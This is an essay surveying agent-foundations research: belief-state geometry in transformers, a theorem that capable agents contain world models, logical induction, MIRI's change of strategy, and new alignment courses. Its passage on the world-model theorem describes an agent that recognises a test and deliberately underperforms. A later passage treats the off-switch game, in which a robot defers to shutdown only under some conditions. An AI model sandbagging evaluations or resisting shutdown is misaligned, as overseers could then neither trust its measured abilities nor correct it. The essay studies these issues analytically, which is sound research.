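A much sharper prediction came from a neighboring field. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) investigated what a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has to represent to predict its data well. Their paper, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

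The data came from a simple hidden machine called Mess3, which has three states, A, B and C. At each step, it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then prints a letter, which has an 85% chance of matching the new state and a 7.5% chance of being each of the other two letters. An observer sees only the letters and has to infer the state.

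Let *η* be the observer's three probabilities for the current state. After the letter *x*, the best possible update is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> is a table with the chance of moving between each pair of states and printing *x*. The bottom of the fraction makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An observer who starts with no idea and sees an A should believe in state A with probability 85%. A second A raises this to about 97%. If the second letter is B instead, the probabilities become about 36% for A, 59% for B and 5% for C.

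Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Every possible sequence of letters gives one point. Each new letter squeezes the whole set of points into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, so the full set is a fractal, with copies inside copies.

Shai and colleagues predicted that this fractal would appear in the internal activity of a network trained only to guess the next letter. Their transformer had four layers and described each position in the text with 64 numbers. They recorded these numbers, *a*, and used linear regression to find the best map to the correct beliefs, *b*:

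$$b\approx Wa+c$$

The mapped points closely matched the predicted fractal. To test whether a regression using 64 numbers could produce almost any shape, the researchers also shuffled which beliefs went with which sequences. The shape then collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle. A map fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%, and the fractal emerged gradually during training.

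Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because the next letter already gives the belief away. If *b*<sub>A</sub> is the probability of state A, the chance that the next letter is A is

$$0.114+0.659\,b_A$$

A network that computed only the chances of the next letter, as its training requires, would therefore contain the same information.

A second process avoids this problem. It prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. If you know where you are in the cycle and have just seen the first bit, it doesn't help you predict the second, but you need to remember it to predict the third. An observer of this process can have 36 different states of belief, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations followed distances between the correct beliefs very closely (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect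 fit). They followed distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (*R*² = 0.31). So the network had kept information about bits beyond the next one, although the full pattern appeared only when all its layers were combined.

This is a good example of experimenters using theory to decide where to look, but the theory doesn't fully explain the result. A hand-built transformer solves the second task perfectly without laying out its beliefs in this linear way, so the layout was partly an experimental discovery. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and their processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols.

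Several of the researchers worked at AI safety organizations, but the prediction came from physics, not from MIRI's agenda. It also concerns systems that only predict. Nothing in the experiment has a goal or makes a choice, so the experiment tests at most half of what a theory of agents would cover.

### From three letters to real language

One problem is that a complete set of beliefs about everything that could affect a page of English would need far more numbers than any network has. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes a way around this. If the data come from five separate parts, tracking beliefs about every combination can take 3<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 242 numbers, while tracking each part separately takes only two numbers per part, or 10 in total. The trained network learned the 10-number version. Another follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric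 structures in transformer representations* (2025), examines how attention, which combines information from different positions in a text, could carry out a restricted form of belief updating.

The evidence from a full-sized language model is much weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search of Gemma-2-9B, an open model that Google released in 2024. Nobody knows the correct beliefs for ordinary English, so the search targeted groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape doesn't prove that the model represents a mixture of beliefs, because the features might just respond to different ranges of a single variable. Only one of 13 candidates passed both a prediction test and a test that altered the model's activity.

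Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used a useful compromise between toy data and real English. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and a 2.5% chance of moving to each neighbor, so it lasted about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter model, about the size of OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018, from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text.

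The new model was never given the active direction. An ideal observer who knew the ring and the first model's exact probabilities could identify the active direction 76% of the time. Jerpelea could read it from the new model's activity 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Much of this success doesn't depend on the ring. Jerpelea trained a control model on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, and this control model reached 52% on the same test documents. The first model's advantage disappeared in the opening stretch of each document, before the direction had changed. We would expect this if the first model had learned how the directions follow one another, because knowing the ring doesn't help in that stretch.

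Jerpelea also asked whether the model represents the eight directions themselves in a ring. At first they seemed to form a perfect one, but this could be an artifact. Just after a switch, the model still represents the previous direction, which is always a neighbor, and this alone would pull neighbors together. When Jerpelea used only the opening stretches, the obvious ring vanished, but a weaker one remained that accounted for 38% of the differences between the eight averages. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items in a ring, the true order fit best. In the control models, the true order's fit was about average.

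This is a careful test of how a model comes to organize its concepts, which is also the subject of Wentworth's natural abstractions work. But the prediction again came from the physicists' theory, and Jerpelea didn't test the conditions for a natural latent. The experiment uses realistic text only with an added variable whose behavior is already known, so it doesn't show which variables a leading model tracks when nobody has added one.

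### A world model from choices alone

A theorem about agents is closer to the field's own questions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a world model, and the proof includes a procedure for recovering that model from their choices alone.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the environment's rules never change. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. The agent must also act without randomness.

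Suppose a robot can clap, whistle or press a button, and a door opens on 30% of presses. You tell the robot either to clap first and then have the door open at most *r* times in 100 presses, or to whistle first and then have it open more than *r* times. A competent robot whistles if *r* is 10, because more than 10 openings are very likely, and claps if *r* is 50. A perfect robot switches at exactly 30, so you can learn that the door opens about 30% of the time by watching only the robot's first action as *r* varies.

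Real agents make mistakes, so the switch may come a little early or late. If *P* is the true probability of some outcome and *P̂* is the estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door and a perfect robot, this guarantees an error of at most 6.5 percentage points when *n* is 101, and 0.65 points when *n* is 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals.

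The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If something happens once in 10,000 tries and *n* is 101, the estimate could be off by 0.14 percentage points, which is 14 times the true probability. A very capable agent can therefore still have inaccurate estimates for unlikely disasters, which are often what safety researchers most want to ask about.

A second theorem shows that agents that optimize only for the next step don't need a world model. To open the door right now, a robot only has to know which button is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

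Unlike older arguments that a rational agent must act as if it had beliefs and a goal, these results assume only competence, which people can measure. The older arguments include Leonard Savage's famous 1954 theorem, which requires strict consistency that current AI systems lack. Richens and colleagues also note that one can assign beliefs and a goal to an agent that acts completely at random, even though it has learned nothing.

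### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience and tried to recover the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors were:

| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
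| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The procedure worked even though every agent violated the theorem's main assumption by failing completely at some goals. Longer goals helped only up to a point, since the procedure can't recover knowledge that an agent doesn't have.

But these agents already contained world models, since each one learned an explicit table of the environment's probabilities and used it to plan. The procedure had no access to the table, so the experiment is a fair test of whether it can recover a world model. The experiment doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent built without a world model will acquire one as it becomes capable, so that claim rests on the proof.

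The result also depends heavily on the proof's definition of a capable agent. Choosing between "at most 30 openings" and "more than 30" is close to answering a question about probability. A language model might be an excellent programmer and still choose badly between such goals, in which case the theorem would guarantee nothing about it. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof needs only a small set of these goals and that other tasks would probably work too, but they leave finding those tasks to future work.

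Google DeepMind researchers proved the theorem, so it doesn't count as a prediction of agent foundations. The two fields are close, though, and Richens and colleagues cite an essay by Wentworth about an older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970. People often quote that result as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it, but it proves much less, since the "model" could be a rule that takes the same action in every state.

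Cifuentes (2026), writing for Altair's agent foundations group Dovetail, later extended the new theorem in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* to agents that can act at random, provided that *δ* is below one half. Without that limit, an agent could toss a coin between the two options. It would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing.

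Cifuentes also found simpler questions, in which the robot chooses between having the door open on one press and having it stay shut on several presses in a row. If the door opens on 30% of presses, a perfect robot prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures in a row (24%). Those two choices are enough to place the probability between 27.6% and 31.8%.

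The last extension covers environments that the agent can't fully see. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, the theorem still implies that an optimal agent knows how the states lead to one another. Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive. The reason is that the goals refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. When every state looks the same, the result no longer holds if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and it might also fail if the agent is penalized for taking too long. Altair's critic worried about this sort of problem, in which a correct proof may not describe the agents people have in mind.

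*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to train language models to simulate the environments in which agents work. This shows that the theorem has influenced applied research, but it doesn't test the theorem. An AI agent working on a computer also faces far more possible states than anyone could list, so researchers would need to make major changes to the procedure before applying it there.

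### Learning about the inside from the outside

The theorem makes it harder to reject all black-box methods, because its procedure recovers something about what an agent has learned without looking inside it. The procedure works even if a company keeps the weights secret. It also avoids a common worry about interpretability, that a tool trained to read a network may have learned the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could use a model recovered this way to check the plans of an AI that understands its environment better than they do.

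The procedure comes with something ordinary tests lack, a proof that connects a set of choices to the agent's knowledge under stated conditions. Such a proof is close to what Wentworth and Soares want from theory, although all the evidence comes from behavior.

The procedure requires the agent to pursue the goals it receives, including the strange ones used in the test. This condition matters for safety because an agent that recognized the test and chose badly on purpose would mislead anyone who relied on the procedure. Even an honest agent may know more than its choices reveal. For example, it may have a good model but plan poorly, in which case examining its internals might find what the procedure missed.

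The procedure is also limited because an agent's behavior depends on both its goal and its model of the world. Richens and colleagues use the behavior to work out the model when the goal is known. You can also try to work out the goal from a known model, though this generally takes observations in several environments. Alignment researchers often know neither for certain, and they usually worry most about the goal.

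## What has the program delivered since 2014?

The main predictions tested on AI systems came from researchers outside MIRI. The most complete result of MIRI's own program is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted.

### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. An algorithm sets new prices every day, while a separate theorem prover slowly outputs the sentences it has proved.

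The traders in this market are programs. Each one sees all the prices up to and including today's and decides how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. A trader has to be efficient, meaning that the time it takes on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Its orders must also change gradually as prices change. After *n* days its net worth is

$$V_n(W)=\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{\varphi}T_i(\varphi)\,\bigl(W(\varphi)-P_i(\varphi)\bigr)$$

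Here *T<sub>i</sub>*(*φ*) is the number of shares of sentence *φ* that the trader buys on day *i* (negative if it sells), and *P<sub>i</sub>*(*φ*) is the price. *W* is any labeling of sentences as true (1) or false (0) that fits what the prover has published so far. A trader exploits the market if *V* has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and all such labelings, meaning the trader can gain without limit while risking only a fixed amount. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

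Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes a proof on day 10, the trader has risked at most five dollars by then and gains 50 cents every day afterward, so a logical inductor can't leave the price at 50 cents.

A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true, though it can never prove either one separately, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost five dollars together and are worth at least ten.

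Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always find prices that no efficient trader can exploit. The algorithm lists the efficient traders, limits their budgets, and combines them into one big trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Then it looks for prices at which the big trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the big trader's orders change gradually as prices change. If it buys a sentence at 40 cents and sells it at 60, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

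### What follows from the definition

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and it takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> days to run on input *n* (about a billion days for input 30). Even so, the day-*n* price of "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" must approach a dollar as *n* grows. If it kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof for that input, and make at least 5 cents. Similarly, if no efficient program can predict the digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents.

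Logical inductors can also handle sentences about their own prices. One example is "the price of this sentence on day *n* will be below 80 cents". Traders buy this sentence if its price is below 80 cents, because it is then true, and sell it if the price is 80 cents or more, because it is then false. The price therefore settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

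One result bears on Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can trust a smarter successor. Roughly, if a logical inductor learned that it would later consider a statement more than 95% likely, it would already consider the statement at least about 95% likely. Gödel's theorem rules out strong forms of this self-trust for systems that reason only by proof. But the logical inductor result covers only trust in later beliefs, and an agent also needs to trust its successor's goals and decisions.

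### What it settled and why nobody runs it

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a good reasoner about logic. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these (a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it), and ten more turned out to follow. This is strong evidence that the definition captures much of the informal idea of a good reasoner, and it is the mathematical half of what Wentworth asks of a True Name. It was real progress, since nobody had a satisfactory answer in 2014.

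Logical induction did not solve the decision problem that had made MIRI interested in logical uncertainty. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. Once the theorem was proved, assuming it false led to a contradiction, from which anything follows in logic. An agent in the five-and-ten problem has the same trouble working out what would happen if it took the 10 when it can prove that it won't. Garrabrant and colleagues had reasons to hope that logical inductors would answer such questions well, but they had no guarantee.

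They also called the algorithm "ultimately impractical". To keep traders within budget, it has to consider their losses under every labeling that fits the proofs so far, and 100 independent sentences can have about 10<sup>30</sup> labelings. Nor can anyone compute in advance how long the prices will take to become accurate, because that would make it possible to decide whether any sentence of arithmetic is provable, which no program can do. If you could compute a deadline by which the price of every provable sentence would rise above any given level, you could search for a proof of a sentence while watching for a price that was still too low after its deadline. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below a dollar.

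The guarantees also don't cover any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor even if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. An algorithm could therefore produce nonsense for its first billion days and still meet the definition, so we can't use the theory to work out what probability Fermat should have given.

The hope was that people would derive practical methods from the logical induction algorithm, as they had from Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of prediction. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested choosing a narrow subject and a small set of very fast traders, then using gradient descent to find approximately stable prices, but they left that experiment to others.

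Mathematicians outside MIRI noticed the result. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a September 2016 post on a mathematics blog, introduced it as work on "fundamental questions" about judging probabilities in mathematics. But in 2018 Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction and were "not supposed to", because its purpose was deconfusion. He valued it because MIRI could now write down a theory, having had none a few years earlier.

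That fairly describes basic research, but the work is hard to fault by that standard, since almost any correct theorem makes someone less confused. It has most clearly influenced other theorists. In a 2020 essay on "radical probabilism", for example, Demski used it to argue for a different view of how rational beliefs change.

MIRI's other results are similar. Its researchers showed how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They also developed new decision theories, and in 2020 Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, which describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) named Cartesian frames and Kosoy's work on incomplete hypotheses as MIRI's most interesting public results that year.

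### A funder's estimate

The most careful outside assessment came in 2017 from Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project. He explained his own doubts about highly reliable agent design, the largest part of the 2014 agenda. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI a grant in 2016 while expressing strong reservations about its research.

Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the work. They ended up with a simple one, much like Soares's 2015 argument about systems that nobody gets a second chance to fix. Their version also includes the claims that builders who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes, and that even minor ones are likely to cause a catastrophe.

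Dewey agreed with much of this, including that AIXI and standard decision theory were unsatisfactory. But he put the chance that the research would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He thought that if the method were going to work on advanced systems, some early results should already help with current ones.

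The lack of support among AI researchers lowered Dewey's estimate to about 20%. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student, along with its own advisers, to review five of MIRI's papers. Some found one paper novel and impressive, but the reviewers overall saw little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey didn't think poor communication explained this, because the reviewers had described the papers accurately. He offered MIRI's decision theory as a counterexample to his own argument, since it had won few supporters among philosophers but he considered it a significant advance.

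His final estimate was about 10%, because he considered another approach more promising. Following Christiano, he proposed training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. He gave this kind of approach about a 75% chance of being the better option, and expected researchers to learn from some early failures whether they needed MIRI's theory.

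Ten percent was still enough for him to want the work to continue, because few other people would do it and he gave weight to the judgment of MIRI's staff, who had written about alignment long before most people took it seriously. He thought MIRI was about the right size.

Soares replied that this was a decent summary of MIRI's case, but he changed the step about minor mistakes. He worried about decisions that seem small early in a design and later make the whole system hard to align, though he didn't expect every small bug to be catastrophic. His example was the choice in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text string in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later. He also thought a careful team would probably notice its AI was misaligned but not know how to fix it.

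Soares addressed the lack of applications by saying that AIXI was a poor example because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He said Bayesian probability and Pearl's causal models had been useful, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be similarly useful. Dewey then asked for a specific failure that the research would prevent. MIRI's side replied that it would help with many failures in a general way. Basic science often helps in this way, but the reply gave Dewey no specific claim to check.

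Dewey has been right so far about what would apply to leading systems. Developers train them on human examples and ratings, and none of the accounts of today's models discussed earlier relies on logical induction or a complete theory of rational choice. It's less clear that his alternative is safe, because it depends on people seeing the steps that actually produce a decision, and newer models can solve many problems without writing their reasoning down.

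### MIRI changes direction

MIRI had begun to diversify its research before Dewey wrote. In May 2016 it announced that half its team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend most of their time for at least a year on aligning machine-learning systems. Progress in deep learning had led them to ask what would happen if methods similar to existing ones led to general AI. They also expected this work to make collaboration with mainstream researchers easier than work on logical uncertainty had.

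One of Taylor and colleagues' problems was how to teach a system a concept without getting strange borderline cases. A machine trained on 100 burritos made by people should make ordinary burritos, not tiny ones that technically count and cost less. But they set a very high standard, such as a guarantee that after some period a system would make no significant mistakes.

In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious project, the search for a replacement for gradient descent that would be transparent from the start. Its leaders thought that an advanced AI built on the same principles as current systems would be too opaque to align. Soares said in 2018 that they were building software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell, so MIRI could now use good engineers as well as an unusual kind of mathematician. He did not expect the new methods to handle tasks like sorting cat pictures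 any time soon, but he thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion before anyone built general AI.

MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares feared that a better understanding of optimization might help people build more powerful AI. He contrasted interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation and makes computing more reliable but not faster, with probability theory, which can't recognize a cat by itself but helped researchers invent the methods that can. Nobody could tell in advance which of the two MIRI's ideas would resemble. Researchers also said they thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about whether their ideas were safe to release, and writing for outsiders took time.

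Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, get scientific feedback and show donors that the work was worth supporting. Even so, by 2020 Open Philanthropy was giving MIRI $4.38 million in a year.

### "Largely failed"

In MIRI's December 2020 update, Soares wrote that the search for an alternative to gradient descent had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main project. He did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The work had also moved too slowly, given how soon he thought general AI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project.

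This verdict applied to the 2017 project, not to all of agent foundations, which MIRI continued on a smaller scale. But the two were closely related. Soares had said in 2018 that anyone who wasn't excited by logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

MIRI (2024) says it began retreating from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned toward public communication and governance in 2023. Malo Bourgon (2024), its new chief executive, explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI considered it very unlikely that alignment researchers would succeed in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more capable than some of its staff expected, while politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously. MIRI's new priority was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Soares and Yudkowsky thought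 people should first make themselves more intelligent and leave alignment to their enhanced successors.

In a note to Bourgon's update, one dissenter at MIRI argued that research was still what the organization did best in the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted MIRI to hire more experimental researchers and use its experience with agent foundations to help regulators write safety standards. Later in 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team told the forum user Roko that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

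### Too hard, mistaken or too slow?

MIRI's own explanation is mainly a lack of time. In a 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was nine years until general AI. If work like Kosoy's needs the century that Soares once guessed, nine years is far too short even if the method is sound. This is the most charitable explanation for the researchers, since it requires them to have been wrong only about speed. But MIRI has been just as pessimistic about other people's alignment research, including experimental work, so its move to policy is not a judgment that theory in particular fails.

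The lack of practical results says less about the method than it seems to. Suppose you think it equally likely that the method works slowly and that it doesn't work at all. If a slow but sound method had only a 10% chance of producing something usable by now, finding nothing usable changes the probability that it is sound from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times1}\approx47\%$$

If you had expected a 50% chance of something usable, the answer would be 33%. These invented numbers illustrate why the record should trouble optimists, such as Soares in 2018, more than people who always expected the work to take generations.

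There is now better evidence that the problems are hard. Logical induction gave a good answer to one problem on the 2014 list but left the question about counterfactual choices open.

MIRI's secrecy prevents outsiders from assessing the program much further. Anyone can check the proofs in *Logical Induction*, and Garrabrant's team published a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). But MIRI warned that its public work after 2017 did not represent its work as a whole. In 2018, for example, Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of a problem about agents that trust their successors, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

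In its 2020 statement, MIRI announced a failure but gave no technical account of what it had tried. Readers therefore can't tell whether the theory was flawed or the programmers handled a good theory badly, and another team could spend years repeating the same attempt. Ordinary research often fails, but other researchers can usually find out how. Even if MIRI had good reasons for secrecy, its largest project did not meet that standard, and funders had to rely mainly on trust in the people working on it.

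## Do universities and theorem-proving AI make it ordinary research now?

MIRI kept much of its later work private, but universities have taken up some of its original questions. In 2026 a student could take a graduate course on the mathematics of alignment and submit a paper about agents to a peer-reviewed alignment journal. That year AI systems also proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, which could matter a great deal to a field with so few people.

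### What universities have taken up

Carnegie Mellon University hosted agent foundations meetings in March 2025 and March 2026. The topics in *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* are close to MIRI's, including embedded agency, reasoning with limited resources, and reflective stability (whether an agent that could rewrite itself would choose to stay as it is). Iliad put logical induction, causality and learning theory on the 2026 program. But these are meetings of 30 to 40 people, and holding them at a university doesn't show that professors have adopted the subject.

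Vincent Conitzer, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon, has taken up part of it. The slides of Conitzer's *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* ask whether agency is a good way to think about AI in the abstract, and what the word would mean if so. They also present a theorem. An assistant cannot do all of the following at once:

- help people with good intentions as much as possible
- avoid giving people with bad intentions the same maximal help
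- give advice that doesn't depend on who is asking

Someone might tell the assistant that a coworker may try to make them unhappy, and ask which tactics to look out for. A complete list would protect an honest person, but a bully could get the same list by asking the same question. An assistant that can't tell them apart must either withhold part of the list from the honest person or give all of it to the bully. This limit applies however developers build the assistant, so the theorem is useful in the way MIRI hoped theory would be, and it doesn't need a definition of an agent.

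At the University of Pennsylvania, Aaron Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* is a graduate course that runs from August to December 2026. It begins with a problem in training on human ratings. Suppose three people rank three answers:

| Rater | First choice | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, yet no single score can match the majority's preferences. One remedy in Roth's course is a "maximal lottery", a random choice that no fixed answer beats by majority vote on average. Here it picks each answer a third of the time. The lottery defines exactly what a divided group should get, but it can't correct raters who are all wrong.

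The course also covers the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. A robot believes with probability *p* that an action would help its user (worth 1) and otherwise that it would do harm (worth −1). It can act at once, or it can wait and let the user decide whether to switch it off. If the user decides wrongly with probability *e*, the two options are worth

$$\text{act: }\;p-(1-p)=2p-1\qquad\qquad\text{wait: }\;p(1-e)-(1-p)\,e=p-e$$

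A robot that thinks the action is probably good will therefore wait only if *e* < 1 − *p*, that is, if the user is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 60% sure defers to a user who errs less than 40% of the time, but at 99% it defers only if the user errs less than 1% of the time. This is a partial answer to the shutdown problem from 2014, but it gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident, and it assumes the robot already wants what its user wants.

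Roth's course and the Carnegie Mellon meetings divide the 2014 agenda between them:

| Topic in 2014 | Agent foundations meetings | Roth's course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic world-models | Embedded agency, abstractions | None |
| Decision theory | Several versions, including updateless decision theory | How to act well on calibrated predictions |
| Logical uncertainty | Logical induction | None |
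| Smarter successors | Reflective stability | AI debate, in which a weaker judge checks stronger systems |
| Corrigibility | Not on the 2026 list | The off-switch game |
| Value learning | Not on the 2026 list | Human ratings, voting rules, learning goals by cooperating with people |

Academics seem to have taken up the questions that fit an existing discipline. Economists have studied how to combine people's preferences since the 1950s, and computer scientists have long studied how a weak verifier can check a powerful prover, but embedded agency did not fit an existing discipline.

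Coverage varies at other universities. The Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto, has a week on agency and decision theory that includes corrigibility. At UT Austin, the AI and Human Objectives Initiative started a talk series in 2025. In an early talk, *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described how the alignment problem might be solved at a technical level. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026) is mostly about current models, economics and policy. Its students heard about reward hacking, cyber capabilities and regulation, and questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

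Some academics share the doubt of Altair's anonymous critic about whether theories of idealized agents fit real ones. *Foundations of Agentic Systems Theory*, from the FAST workshop, points out that agents built on language models behave neither like the rational agents of economics nor like people. The workshop's organizers want to find out how much of the existing theory applies.

### Should it look like a normal field?

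In November 2023, Nora Ammann and two other agent foundations researchers asked where the field stood, what was holding it back and how to make it grow, in *What's next for the field of agent foundations*. Their discussion implicitly raised the question of how much the field should resemble ordinary research.

Climate science is an attractive model for agent foundations. A climate scientist may have joined the field to limit global warming, but no journal would reject a good paper on ocean currents because it doesn't reduce emissions. Similarly, alignment could be the reason people study agents without being the standard for judging every result. However, climate scientists can check their theories against the actual climate. Agent foundations would lose the main check on its definitions if it no longer required its work to eventually help with real systems.

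The field now has one of the usual institutions of research, a peer-reviewed journal. Alignment Journal pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Kosoy is on its senior editorial board, and its advisers include Hutter, Christiano and Conitzer. Cifuentes's extension of the world-model theorem is under review there, though the journal had found only one of the two reviewers it wanted. The journal makes the field's work much easier for outsiders to judge than it was when MIRI worked in private. It may also strengthen the incentive that worries Wentworth, by giving researchers who need publications another reason to choose problems they can finish.

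The clearest sign of academic interest in theory-first research comes from cryptographers. Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, started the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the former OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai. They want to define safety properties precisely and then design systems that provably have them, and they cite modern cryptography as a precedent.

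The precedent is a good one. In the early 1980s Goldwasser and Silvio Micali asked what it should mean for an encrypted message to reveal nothing. In a version of their definition, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has

$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}]\le\tfrac12+\text{a negligible amount}$$

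Now suppose voters use a public key to encrypt "yes" or "no", and the same message always produces the same code. An attacker can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches the vote. No such scheme meets the definition, however hard its code is to break. Engineers could see from the definition that they had to change their designs to include some randomness.

RESI's founders add that definitions and working designs develop together. MIRI's work on logical induction produced a definition without a practical design. But cryptographers had decades to attack one another's schemes and replace the ones that failed. RESI says its own approach "has to be" fast enough.

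### A theorem for $135,000

Few people work on alignment theory, so AI that does mathematics could enormously increase how much of this theory gets produced. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that its AI had produced. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) picked out about a dozen and wrote that any one of them could have been the result of the year in some area.

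Resolution, an AI safety startup, has used AI on mathematics that its own research needs. In *Import AI 478*, Jack Clark (2026) describes how the startup produced a computer-checked proof of the resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka first proved in 1964. The theorem matters for singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to explain how models like neural networks learn.

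A network with two weights shows the connection. Suppose it multiplies its input by *w*<sub>1</sub> and then by *w*<sub>2</sub>, and the right output is always 0. Its error is proportional to (*w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>)², so it is perfect whenever either weight is 0. The perfect settings form a cross. In a simpler model with error *w*<sub>1</sub>² + *w*<sub>2</sub>², only one point is perfect. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the areas in which the error is at most *ε* are

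$$\text{cross: }\;4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(1+\ln\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right)\qquad\qquad\text{point: }\;\pi\varepsilon$$

For an error of one in a million, the cross has about 10,000 times as much room. In Watanabe's theory, how fast this room shrinks as *ε* gets smaller affects how well an idealized learner generalizes. The rate is easy to calculate here because the error is a product of powers of the weights. Hironaka's theorem implies, roughly, that a change of coordinates can put much more complicated error functions into this form near any point.

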